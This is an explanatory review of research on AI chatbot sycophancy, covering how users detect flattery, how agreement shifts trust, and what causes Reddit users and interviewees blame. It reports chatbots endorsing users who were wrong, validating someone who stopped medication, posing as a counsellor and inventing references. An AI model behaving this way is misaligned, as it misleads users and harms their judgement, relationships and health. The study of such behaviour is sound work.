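A sycophantic chatbot and an honest one give the same verdict whenever the user is right, so the more confident users are that they are right, the less suspicious they should find agreement. Suppose Dana is 80% sure that her candle plan is sound, and an honest chatbot approves 90% of sound plans and 10% of unsound ones. She should then expect an honest chatbot to approve hers 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), while a pure flatterer approves every plan. If she starts out thinking that the chatbot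 is equally likely to be either, its approval should raise her estimate that it is a flatterer only from 50% to 57%. If she had been certain that the plan was sound, the estimate would rise to just 53%.

Sycophancy is easier to notice when it is repeated. If the chatbot approved five unrelated plans and Dana was 80% sure that each was good, her estimate of the chance that it is sycophantic should reach 82%. This may be another reason why students who missed sycophancy in a 15-minute session had noticed it over months of ordinary use.

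A second answer would help more, but users rarely see one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?" The chatbot is likely to agree, and also likely to agree with someone who asks whether films are getting shorter. Either answer looks reasonable by itself, and few people ask both questions. The students in the debugging experiment used both chatbots, but on different programs, so even they never compared two answers to the same question.

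Habits from human conversation can also mislead users. *Technological folie à deux*, an article on chatbots and mental health, points out that people use a speaker's confidence to judge how far to change their minds, which works badly with a chatbot that sounds sure of everything.

For social advice, there may be no fact that could expose sycophancy. Dana and Piotr could subtract £14 from £12, but if Dana had asked whether she was right to leave Piotr out of a meeting with a supplier, no calculation would have settled it. In the study by Rehani and colleagues, readers rated chatbots out of 5 for uncritical agreement. Chatbots instructed to challenge the user averaged 2.39 in conversations about moral questions and 3.04 in conversations about personal ones, while flattering chatbots averaged 4.36 and 4.56. Readers therefore found the two kinds harder to tell apart on personal matters, even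 with a questionnaire to guide them.

### Noticing the tone and noticing the effect

Users can see a compliment on the screen, but to notice that a conversation has changed their judgement, they would have to know what they would have thought without it. The average changes in the political experiments were also too small for most people to notice in themselves. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that sycophantic chatbots made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain.

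Rathje and colleagues separated the tone of sycophancy from its content in their third experiment. Some of the sycophantic chatbots supplied facts that supported the participant's view, while others offered only validation. The disagreeable chatbots also argued either with facts or without them. When the chatbots supplied facts, the sycophantic ones left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable ones did, but there was no difference when they didn't. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

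A user can therefore discount every compliment and still be misled. If Piotr skips the sentence that calls his plan creative, he may still read four true reasons why subscription businesses succeed and none why they fail. The reply contains no false statements and no sign that anything was left out.

A warning doesn't solve this problem either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some saw a banner above the conversation warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". They rated the chatbot slightly less objective (by 0.11 standard deviations) than people who saw no banner did. They were also slightly less convinced that they were in the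 right, but that difference, 0.08 standard deviations, could easily be chance. A small benefit remains possible, because the margin of error extends to a reduction of 0.19, and the researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect that would matter.

The banner also had no detectable effect on how understood and validated people felt. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that participants may have believed the warning about other people but doubted that it applied to themselves.

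A user who applies the warning to their own conversation may still be misled. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who, unlike real people, reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies. A sycophantic chatbot can still make this user more likely, on average, to spiral into a false belief.

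### What people believe when they notice nothing

People who don't notice sycophancy presumably have no explanation for it, but they may still explain the agreement, often favourably. Those who call a sycophantic chatbot unbiased seem to think it considered the question fairly and agreed with them. During the first week, Dana could have said that the chatbot liked the plan because the plan was good. That explanation assumes the chatbot can judge a business and gives its honest verdict, so it would not occur to her that the chatbot had failed in competence or values.

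One student in the debugging experiment nearly stated this view outright, saying "if I'm wrong, the [chatbot] should correct me". Someone who believes that would take the lack of a correction as evidence that they were right. The same student was one of the seven who noticed a difference, and said the sycophantic chatbot had simply told them their thoughts were right. The student explained that it hadn't given alternative ideas because they hadn't asked for any.

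There is still little evidence for favourable explanations. Participants in the political experiments rated the chatbots' bias because researchers asked them to, and some may not have thought about it before. A rating of "unbiased" also doesn't show whether a person believes the chatbot knows the facts, has no stake in the argument or shares their common sense.

Other people notice a problem but blame themselves. Bo and colleagues describe a student who thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because the student hadn't asked open-ended questions. That was partly true, since the researchers had encouraged students to start from their own ideas, but the chatbot also had instructions never to offer alternatives. This student and the one who blamed their own uninformed questions were both among the twelve who reported no difference between the chatbots. Because they blamed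 their own prompts, they had little reason to suspect the chatbot.

This affects how researchers should ask about causes. Researchers who ask "Why did the chatbot flatter you?" tell people about something they may not have noticed and prompt them to explain it on the spot. Asking "Why did the chatbot agree with you?" instead lets people answer that they were right.

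## Does agreement make users rate a chatbot as more capable, more honest or both?

In three experiments with 2,405 people, agreement led participants to rate a chatbot as both more capable and more honest. Other researchers have found that sycophancy lowers trust. These results conflict less than they seem, because some of the chatbots flattered people far more openly than others, and the researchers compared them with very different alternatives. Almost all of this evidence is about trust, though some participants commented on why a chatbot had agreed with them.

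### Approval compared with disapproval

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorse users' actions. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's verdict was that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

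The experiments tested how people react to such approval. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the style experiment (804 people), the reply was also either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. In the source experiment (801 people), researchers told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, although AI had written every reply.

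In the live-chat experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with GPT-4o over eight turns. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial chatbots do.

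The table shows how much approval changed people's ratings, in points. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Style experiment | Source experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
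| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the style and live-chat experiments, approval raised performance trust by 6–8% and moral trust by 6–9%. It had a much larger effect on participants' belief that they were in the right, which rose by 25–62%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

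### Why both kinds of trust rose

Participants rated the chatbot on ten items from the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. Four measured performance trust by whether the chatbot was dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. The other six measured moral trust by whether it was moral, truthful, considerate and genuine, and had integrity and goodwill. Only some of the moral items concern honesty. Someone who has just read that they did nothing wrong might call the chatbot considerate without thinking about whether it was truthful, and the combined moral score doesn't separate the two.

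People can reasonably treat agreement as evidence that an adviser is capable. Suppose Dana is 80% sure she was right to leave Piotr out of the meeting with their supplier. She thinks a good judge of such matters would be correct 90% of the time and a poor one 50%, and that the chatbot is equally likely to be either. If it says she was right, the chance that it is a good judge rises from 50% to 60%. If it says she was wrong, the chance falls to 34%.

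Similar reasoning doesn't justify a rise in moral trust. If Dana suspected flattery, approval should make her slightly more suspicious, so she should rate an approving chatbot as more capable but less honest. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated it higher on both, so perhaps few of them suspected flattery. They may also have based their ratings partly on how much they liked the verdict. Cheng and colleagues had expected something like this, because earlier research found that people judge algorithms as fairer and more trustworthy when the outcome favours them.

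General liking doesn't fully explain the ratings, however, because participants in the source experiment did distinguish between the two kinds of trust when they had a reason to. Those who believed a person had written the reply rated its source 1.09 points higher on moral trust, but only 0.56 points higher on performance trust, than those who believed an AI had written it. They apparently doubted an AI's morals more than its ability. Approval, by contrast, raised both kinds of trust by 0.68 points.

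Participants' comments also suggest that many took the approval at face value and so saw no failure to explain. Cheng and colleagues write that people frequently called the sycophantic chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest". But *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that only 7% of comments on the sycophantic chatbots described them as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of comments on the critical ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Approval therefore made people neither more nor less likely to volunteer the word "objective", even though both chatbots in the live chat had their verdicts fixed in advance.

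### An AI label changes trust more than influence

The source experiment also showed that people can trust a reply less without being less influenced by it. People who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less, rated its quality lower and were less likely to want more advice from the same source. Yet the label had no detectable effect on how strongly they believed they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar result with their warning banner.

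One possible reason is that people judge an argument separately from its source. A user can doubt that a machine has integrity and still accept its point that a flatmate was being unreasonable, particularly if they already suspected it. Perceived objectivity may matter more than the label. In the source experiment, approval strengthened people's belief that they were right by 0.72 points more if they considered the adviser objective. Cheng and colleagues measured this perception but did not manipulate it, so people may have called the source objective because they found its approval convincing.

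The study compared an AI label with a human one, so it doesn't show the effect of adding a label to an unlabelled chatbot. Most people who open a chatbot already know it is an AI.

### A penalty for disagreement

None of these experiments included a neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies as approval, so they compared approval only with disapproval. The gap in trust could mean that people reward agreement, that they penalise a chatbot for condemning them, or both. Dana's calculations suggest the penalty could be larger, since criticism lowered her estimate of the chatbot by 16 percentage points and approval raised it by only 10.

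Naveed and Fain assigned each of 200 people in the United States to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, including one with no added instructions. Each person discussed three proposals with the chatbot: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the chatbot had treated their viewpoint respectfully, that they trusted its information and reasoning, and that they were satisfied.

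The accuracy-first version scored 0.71 to 0.81 points lower on respect than the other three versions and 0.47 to 0.64 points lower on satisfaction. Its average trust rating was 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary chatbot. People didn't actively distrust it, but they trusted it less, even though it had held on to far more correct answers in the benchmark tests.

The two sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one. If people simply rewarded agreement, a chatbot told never to contradict them should have scored best. The ordinary version was already very agreeable, so people may have been penalising a chatbot that agreed less than they expected. The trust question was about information and reasoning, which is closer to performance trust than to moral trust, and Naveed and Fain didn't ask whether the chatbot seemed honest.

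The study cautions that its instructions did not separate agreement from tone. The accuracy-first prompt told the model to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise, keep its answers brief and stay respectful. Participants may have disliked the disagreement, the brisk manner or both. Some may also have found it uncomfortable to doubt their own views. Participants became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the ordinary one, but the overall difference among the four versions fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests.

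The accuracy-first version did not appear to give worse help. In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails, one about headphones that were delivered incorrectly and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. People using the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to each draft on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic version. Another AI model graded the emails and found no detectable difference in final quality. Naveed and Fain did not measure trust in this study, so we can't tell from it whether people are more willing to trust a critical chatbot when they want to improve something.

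In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 participants talked to a chatbot that reinforced their view, opposed it or presented a balanced position. Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the reinforcing one and 4.56 for the opposing one. The difference between the balanced and reinforcing chatbots could be chance, but trust in both was clearly higher than in the opposing one. People seem to mind opposition much more than a lack of support.

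Yu and Rau also found that criticism lowered ratings, but that support helped only up to a point. Across their five levels of reply, trust and perceived competence rose from criticism to neutrality or polite support, then fell when the reply praised the user and took their side. The trust questions combined honesty with reliability, while the competence questions covered competence, credibility and knowledge. Both scores followed the same pattern, so excessive praise appears to damage a chatbot's reputation for ability as well as for good faith.

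### When flattery costs trust

Most studies of sycophancy mix agreement with praise, but Sun and Wang (2026) varied them separately in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. They had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o, which outlined the benefits and risks and then asked for their opinion. For some participants, the chatbot adopted their view and offered only supporting points, while for others it continued to present both sides. It also either complimented them, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", or stayed neutral and professional.

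Participants then rated whether the chatbot's responses felt artificial, whether its messages seemed insincere and whether it was pretending in order to please users. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to produce an authenticity score out of 7.

| Manner | Adopted the user's view | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic but made a neutral one seem more authentic. Perceived authenticity predicted trust, which included ratings of how reliable, informed and expert the chatbot was. As in Yu and Rau's results, users who doubted a chatbot's sincerity also tended to doubt its ability. Rehani and colleagues likewise found that readers who considered a chatbot flattering and eager to please tended to rate its information as poorer (correlations of −.27 and −.33 in two studies).

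Sun and Wang conclude that complimentary agreement reduces trust, but their evidence is indirect. It comes from a statistical path in which the chatbot's behaviour affects how authentic it seems, which then affects trust. Along that path, compliments made the effect of agreement on ratings of reliability and expertise 0.16 points worse. Two other paths raised the same ratings. Agreement provoked less irritation and resistance, which added 0.25 points, and compliments gave people a stronger sense of human contact, which added another 0.16. A chatbot that both agreed and flattered may therefore have gained more trust by being pleasant than it lost by seeming fake.

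Participants also hardly noticed the difference in manner. The complimentary version averaged 4.97 on a scale of how warm, friendly and complimentary the chatbot seemed, and the neutral one averaged 4.81. In written comments, 26 of the roughly 56 people whose chatbot both agreed and paid compliments expressed scepticism about it, and one compared it to a "yes man". Ten people criticised the usefulness of an overly agreeable chatbot, saying it had added little to the discussion. By contrast, one person with the neutral, agreeable version attributed the agreement to having made "good points about the future of driverless cars".

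The strongest evidence of lost trust comes from *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), an early experiment that asked 100 people factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Participants gave a first answer, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final answer. Half used standard ChatGPT and half used a version that Carro had instructed to agree with them. Everyone had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the next two. In the standard group, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of 50 in the sycophantic group.

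The real loss of trust may have been greater. A sycophantic chatbot repeats the user's own answer, so anyone who consulted it and kept their first guess was counted as following its advice. On the other hand, Carro excluded 70 people from the results, some because the sycophantic chatbot had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. The remaining participants had used a chatbot that agreed with them unusually consistently, and Carro describes its agreement as highly exaggerated.

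### What could reconcile the results

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to attribute a result to any single difference. The table also includes the debugging study by Bo and colleagues.

| Study | Subject | Alternative to the agreeable chatbot | Could users check the answers? | Result for the agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | One that condemned the user | No | More performance trust and moral trust |
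| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions | One that put accuracy first | Only partly | More trust in the ordinary, already agreeable version |
| Bo and colleagues | Faulty programs | One that corrected mistakes | In principle, but novices struggled | No clear difference |
| Sun and Wang | Self-driving cars | One that gave both sides | Only partly | Less authentic with compliments, more authentic without |
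| Carro | Factual questions | Standard ChatGPT | Half saw the correct answers | Less reliance |

Users who can check a chatbot's answers can discover that its agreement was worthless. Carro tested this by showing half of each group the correct answer after every question. Among people who used the sycophantic chatbot, self-reported trust fell clearly for those who saw the answers (p = 0.0016) but not for those who didn't (p = 0.26). Their behaviour differed less. If the halves were equal in size, 13 of the 25 who saw the answers followed the chatbot throughout, compared with 16 of the 25 who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

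Of the 16 people who followed the sycophantic chatbot without seeing the answers, 15 said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 said they thought so because it tended to agree with them. Very obvious agreement can therefore arouse distrust even when people have no proof of an error, though checkable errors probably make sycophancy more damaging.

The evidence on conspicuous praise is more direct, because Sun and Wang varied praise separately from agreement. Their experiment supports the idea that compliments make agreement look insincere, though the effect was small and they tested it on only one topic. In the style experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a warm, human-like style reduced the gain in moral trust from approval by 0.57 points but had no detectable effect on the gain in performance trust. If the 0.61-point gain in the earlier table applies to the neutral style,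 as is usual in this kind of analysis, approval in a warm style added almost nothing to moral trust. This experiment is the best available sign that obvious friendliness can make people doubt a chatbot's honesty without making them doubt its ability, but the effect on moral trust only just reached statistical significance.

Rehani and colleagues found that readers trusted a chatbot more when it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation (correlations of .24 and .25) and less when it seemed eager to please. People may accept a chatbot that seems interested in them but not one that seems to want their approval. Nobody has tested this by varying enthusiasm and eagerness to please separately.

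People may also tolerate more validation when the topic is personal. Yu and Rau found that excessive praise reduced trust and perceived competence more visibly in conflicts at work than in private life. In personal relationship conflicts, the most extreme flattery even made the chatbot seem warmer again. However, different people answered the work and personal questionnaires, and the milder loss of trust appeared only in some of the personal conflicts. The topic also can't be the whole explanation, since Naveed and Fain's participants preferred the more agreeable chatbots when discussing plastics and the working week.

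Two other explanations remain untested. Users may rate a chatbot lower the more harshly it disagrees with them. The critical chatbot in the live chat condemned people's behaviour, while Sun and Wang's balanced one only mentioned the other side. Questionnaires that draw attention to flattery, as Yu and Rau's did, may also lower the trust ratings people give in them.

No experiment has varied checkability, praise and subject together, so their combined effect is unknown. The candle plan involved open praise, a business question and an error that Dana and Piotr could check with one subtraction. The findings from Carro and from Sun and Wang suggest that they would have been quick to distrust the chatbot. But participants in those studies were answering quiz questions or discussing self-driving cars, not asking about a business they hoped would succeed.

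## What causes do users name once they notice sycophancy?

Users who notice sycophancy give both competence and values explanations, but most of the recorded causes concern aims. Users think the company wants to keep its customers, training rewarded pleasing answers, or the chatbot learned from people who like agreement. Nobody has established how common each belief is. The most direct evidence comes from one online forum. The next best comes from interviews in which 34 young adults said who was responsible for a chatbot's behaviour, which isn't quite the same as saying what caused it.

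### Six months of posts about ChatGPT

For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana studied r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members that OpenAI does not run. Many people complain about flattery without knowing the word "sycophancy", so the researchers used 73 search terms taken from academic papers on sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts from July to December 2025, along with 140,416 comments, from 54,014 users in total.

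The researchers identified the explanations by closely reading part of this material and grouping what users described into themes. They also listed words associated with some themes and counted how much of the discussion contained them, which gives a rough idea of how often those subjects came up.

The counts are very rough. The search terms included "flattery" and "sycophantic", but also "letter", "press", "conversation" and "somewhat", which must have brought in many unrelated discussions. Noshin and colleagues removed irrelevant posts by hand when reading for themes, but they describe the counts as covering the whole dataset.

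The researchers also reworded every quotation so that nobody could trace it to its writer, which makes the users' explanations harder to classify. Even a careful paraphrase could change "it can't tell me I'm wrong" (a competence explanation) to "it won't tell me I'm wrong" (a values explanation), or the reverse.

### How users test a chatbot

Some users recognise sycophancy by its stock phrases, such as praise for the question or a closing offer to do more. Others test the chatbot with something they already know. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up gave it weak business ideas and found that it supported them all. Some try the same prompt in Claude or Gemini, look the answer up elsewhere, or compare versions of ChatGPT. Others rephrase a question and get contradictory answers.

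These tests can influence how users explain what they find. If ChatGPT reverses its answer when a user rewords the question, the user learns that it can produce both answers and that which one it gives depends on the wording. One user had seen this happen with dental care, medicine and cars, and concluded that the system seemed optimised to agree with people instead of informing them. A comparison with Claude is weaker evidence about the cause, because if Claude finds a flaw in a plan that ChatGPT missed, ChatGPT might just be less able.

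Users can read the stock phrases at the start and end of a reply as a failure of either values or competence. Noshin and colleagues report that some users took the closing offers as an attempt to keep them talking, and that users saw flattery as a sign that the model lacked analytical depth.

Users can also misremember earlier versions. One person remembered the April 2025 release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable. But the flattering update that OpenAI had to withdraw came out that April.

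### Five causes

Noshin and colleagues report that forum users attribute sycophancy to training, business decisions and users' own behaviour. They list the inability to read context separately, among complaints about harm. They did not sort the causes by type of explanation, target of blame or remedy, so the last three columns of the table are inferences from what users wrote.

| Cause | Example | Type of explanation | Target of blame | Remedy it implies |
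|---|---|---|---|---|
| By-product of training on ratings | Raters preferred answers that affirmed their views, so the model learned to agree | Mostly values, though perhaps nobody chose the result | The company's methods and the raters | Reward accuracy and useful criticism |
| Human taste in the training data | People value agreement above facts, and the model learned from people | Neither fits cleanly | Other people | Different data, or a change in what people value |
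| Deliberate design for engagement | The company keeps users satisfied so that they stay, as social networks do | Values | The company | Stop designing for engagement |
| The user's own prompting | Contradictory messages leave the model little to do but agree | Competence, limited by the input | The user | Clearer, more neutral questions |
| Inability to read context | The model can't tell whether someone who claims to be from Mars is joking or unwell | Competence | The model | A more capable model, or a person who can step in |

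The engagement explanation is the clearest example of Piotr's view. Users who gave it thought OpenAI wanted to attract subscribers, keep people using the product and avoid liability. One user cited what they said was GPT-4o's system prompt, posted on GitHub, which included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". If the text is genuine, OpenAI asked for some form of mirroring. But a chatbot can match someone's tone without accepting their claims, and Naveed and Fain found plenty of sycophancy in a model they had given no system prompt. The instruction may have made the sycophancy worse, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause.

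The Mars example is the clearest statement of Dana's view. The user wrote that a person would recognise dangerous beliefs and intervene, and that ChatGPT lacks this ability. Another complaint could describe a failure of either competence or values. Someone with health anxiety asked for figures about an illness, and ChatGPT supplied them without question and then offered to do more. It may have failed to detect that the figures would feed the anxiety. It may also have prioritised the user's satisfaction over their health, which would fit its repeated offers of help. The user described the harm but did not say which explanation they had in mind.

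### Causes that fit neither type

The user who blamed training on ratings called sycophancy a side effect. This is a values explanation in the sense that approval came before accuracy, even if nobody at the company decided it should. But the same user might think the company tried to build an accurate assistant and did it badly, which would be a competence explanation about the company, close to "They released it half-finished". Knowing what the company knew would help to separate the two explanations. The side effect looks like a mistake if the company discovered it after release, but more like a choice if the company had measured it for years and left it in place.

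The training-data explanation is even harder to classify as a failure of competence or of values. On this account, the model could not have learned anything else from the text it received, which suggests a limit on its ability. Yet what it learned was other people's habit of putting pleasantness first. The user who proposed this thought flattery would probably persist unless society changed its view of agreeableness. Yao and colleagues' tests give the explanation some support, because models already leaned towards a user's claim after pretraining. The tests don't support the user's prediction, however, because companies choose the data and train the model further.

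*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that preference training alters the same internal settings, called weights, that hold a model's knowledge and skills, and that the pretrained model already reflects the norms and omissions of its data. Many people instead imagine preference training as a removable filter over a neutral model. This belief could lead users who blame training for sycophancy to the wrong remedy, because skipping preference training would not produce an honest adviser.

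Users who blamed themselves also meant different things. One thought the chatbot was a mirror that reflects a person's tone and ideas without understanding them, so muddled input produces empty agreement. This resembles "I left out the postage", but adds that the model never understands. Another thought that users collectively shape ChatGPT, and told others that they were getting irritating praise because people such as the writer enjoy it. This shifts the blame to other users and comes closer to a values explanation, since the system gives people what they reward.

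The idea that users collectively shape a model is partly right. According to Lin, a model's weights stay fixed during ordinary use, so one person's conversation does not immediately change the next person's answers. But companies may reuse stored conversations in later training, and users' taste for praise could influence the answers other people get over months.

Lin also points out that "folk" in "folk theory" describes a way of explaining things, not the explainer's education. The same person can hold both technical and informal accounts. A user might cite RLHF in one comment and write in the next that ChatGPT just wants to be liked, so researchers who assign each person a single explanation may miss part of what that person thinks.

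### How common the explanations are

Noshin and colleagues give a frequency for only one of the five causes, RLHF, which users blamed in about 0.05% of the discussion. If that is a share of all posts and comments, it comes to roughly 72. The figure probably reflects users' vocabulary more than their beliefs, because a word list built around RLHF would miss someone who wrote "they trained it to suck up to us".

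The researchers say only that "many users" believed the business explanation, and they use the same phrase for technical explanations, so we can't conclude that forum users blamed the company's motives more often than its methods. The examples show the range of beliefs users hold, but not what proportion of users hold each one.

The forum's members are also unlikely to be typical. The researchers acknowledge that Reddit users tend to be younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than the general public, and people who join a discussion of flattery have usually noticed it already. Some members know too much about AI to count as lay users. By July 2025 they could also have read OpenAI's own account of the withdrawn update, so those who give the same explanation may be repeating what they read rather than what they worked out from using the chatbot.

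### Workarounds

Users wrote far more about how to stop sycophancy than about RLHF. About 7.97% of the discussion was about custom prompts or instructions, though words such as "prompt" are so common on this forum that the comparison exaggerates the difference. People told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, play a critical role, or list their blind spots. One user gave it detailed notes from counselling sessions and told it to imitate the therapist.

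Some users changed how they worded their prompts. One said that if you ask ChatGPT whether bananas cause allergies and add that you felt ill after eating one, it will lean towards telling you to avoid them. This user recommended asking for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead, so that the model can't predict what you want to hear. Another compared ChatGPT to a toddler who hears only the X in "don't do X", and advised telling it what to do rather than what not to do. A third found that instructions beginning with "Be" worked better than those beginning with "You are", because they sounded more like commands.

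Some of these methods imply a cause. The advice about bananas implies that the chatbot follows hints about what the user wants, while the comparison with a toddler implies that it has trouble understanding instructions. But most methods fit several explanations. Someone who blames the company's greed and someone who blames a training accident could both ask for blunt criticism, so researchers can't infer a person's explanation from their settings.

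The user with the start-up instructed ChatGPT to challenge mistakes and reported that it now did so. This suggests that ChatGPT was already able to criticise, although Dana could still doubt its judgement about when to do so. Other users thought that customising ChatGPT made it less intelligent overall, which would be a drawback of removing the flattery this way.

The remaining responses were to ignore the praise, move to another chatbot or stop using AI for personal matters. One user had learned to skip the compliments and go straight to the start of the answer. The start-up user also switched to Grok, a rival chatbot, after it called an offensive joke rude. Another user had stopped asking AI for companionship or recommendations, and described its flattery as manipulation and themselves as deceived. That is effectively a values explanation, although the user did not make clear whether the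 model or the company was manipulating them.

### Whom interview participants blamed

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, asked people who was responsible when a chatbot behaved manipulatively. They started from dark patterns, which are website designs that mislead or pressure people, such as a hidden opt-out button. Earlier research had found that people overwhelmingly blame the company for these, since somebody must have designed the button. Shi and colleagues wanted to know whether people also blame the company when the manipulation is in a chatbot's words.

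Researchers interviewed 34 people over video for 60 to 90 minutes each. Every participant read 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one in random order. They asked whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, which one the participant preferred, and what a user could do about it. Participants who saw manipulation also said who was responsible.

Two of the scenarios were about sycophancy. In one, a user asks for an honest guess at their IQ, with no flattery, and the chatbot places them in the top 1–2% of the population. In the other, a user has stopped taking medication and feels they are on a spiritual path, and the chatbot says it is proud of them. Only 17 of the 34 participants recognised the flattery about IQ as manipulative.

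In Shi and colleagues' study, blame depended heavily on the scenario. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it supplied made-up academic references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. Participants may have seen the false licence as something a person set up and the false references as more like a malfunction. For flattery, Shi and colleagues report only that 6 participants held the user responsible and give no figures for the company or the model, so the study doesn't show whom most people blame for sycophancy.

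Participants who blamed the company reasoned that it had built the system to behave this way, or allowed it to, probably for its own benefit. One thought it had done so intentionally. Those who blamed the model gave more varied reasons. One suspected that the model was biased, and another thought it was in its nature to respond to input. Neither reason is clearly about competence or values. Others divided the blame, and one felt that the company's disclaimer put it in a "grey area". A few participants blamed nobody.

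The participant quoted as blaming the user said that people "just blindly trust" the chatbot. Blind trust explains why people believe flattery, but not why the chatbot flatters them. Someone could blame the user for believing the IQ estimate and still think the company designed the chatbot to please.

The interview questions also favoured values explanations. The question about responsibility was for participants who saw manipulation, and someone who thought the chatbot had merely overestimated the user's IQ would have had no reason to call it manipulative. When participants saw no manipulation, the interviewer gave them a definition of the behaviour. The published definition of excessive flattery refers to building emotional rapport and to a possible increase in satisfaction or engagement. Participants who heard a similar definition were given a possible motive before being asked who was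 to blame.

Some participants suggested a purpose for the behaviour. One said the chatbot in the medication scenario was "echoing your view so you stay engaged". More generally, Shi and colleagues found that some people described the model as trying to persuade them, while others insisted that it only predicted text. Still others accepted that the model has no inner life but spoke as if it cared or felt disappointed. The researchers did not count these groups. Their participants were all under 30, and about half studied or worked in computing, data science or technology design, so a broader sample might divide quite differently.

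### When users see no failure

Participants did not always object to manipulation they recognised. They preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 such cases (18.4%). For flattery, they did so in 8 of 25 cases (32%), though the 25 presumably include people who recognised it only after hearing the definition. One participant did not fully believe the IQ estimate but liked having a definite number. Another said that the chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". This participant accepted that the chatbot was trying to please and saw little wrong with it, so users can explain sycophancy as a matter of values without objecting to it.

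Noshin and colleagues found about equal amounts of positive and negative discussion of sycophancy on Reddit, at 9.96% and 9.46%. They used a list that marks words as positive or negative, so the figures don't separate praise for flattery from praise for a rival chatbot that avoids it. The posts themselves are better evidence that some people value what others call sycophancy. These users were often dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. They wrote that ChatGPT's validation had helped them recognise abuse, criticise themselves less or get through a mental health crisis, and some said it had saved their lives.

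One user, who claimed to work in mental health, argued that GPT-4o told people it had taken courage to seek help, rather than simply telling them they were wonderful. Another invoked the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who thought therapists should offer clients "unconditional positive regard". When someone worried about an article in which a divorcing woman found ChatGPT's constant validation helpful, another user replied that outsiders did not know what she needed and that her life had improved.

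These users may be denying that sycophancy occurred rather than excusing it. If a frightened person needs to hear that asking for help was brave, and it was, then a chatbot that says so is giving good advice and isn't being sycophantic. There would then be no failure to explain, and a researcher who asks why the chatbot was sycophantic has assumed something these users dispute.

But a user's comfort doesn't reliably show that validation was the right response. A therapist can accept a client completely and still question a plan to stop treatment. One of Shi and colleagues' participants found the approving reply about medication heart-warming, then read the neutral version, which recommended speaking to a healthcare provider. The participant began to wonder, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?", and felt deceived by the first answer. Someone who sees only the approving reply can't make that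 comparison, and a person in distress may be the least likely to look for another answer.

Reddit users also described the damage. Some worried that ChatGPT would always side with people who were cutting themselves off from friends. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction, and another 1.29% concerned trust. One user had been convinced that a project would succeed, then learned that others thought the chatbot's people-pleasing was intentional. The user abandoned the project and wrote that they could no longer tell what was real. Believing the praise was deliberate seems to have led the user to discount all of it, including any that the project deserved.

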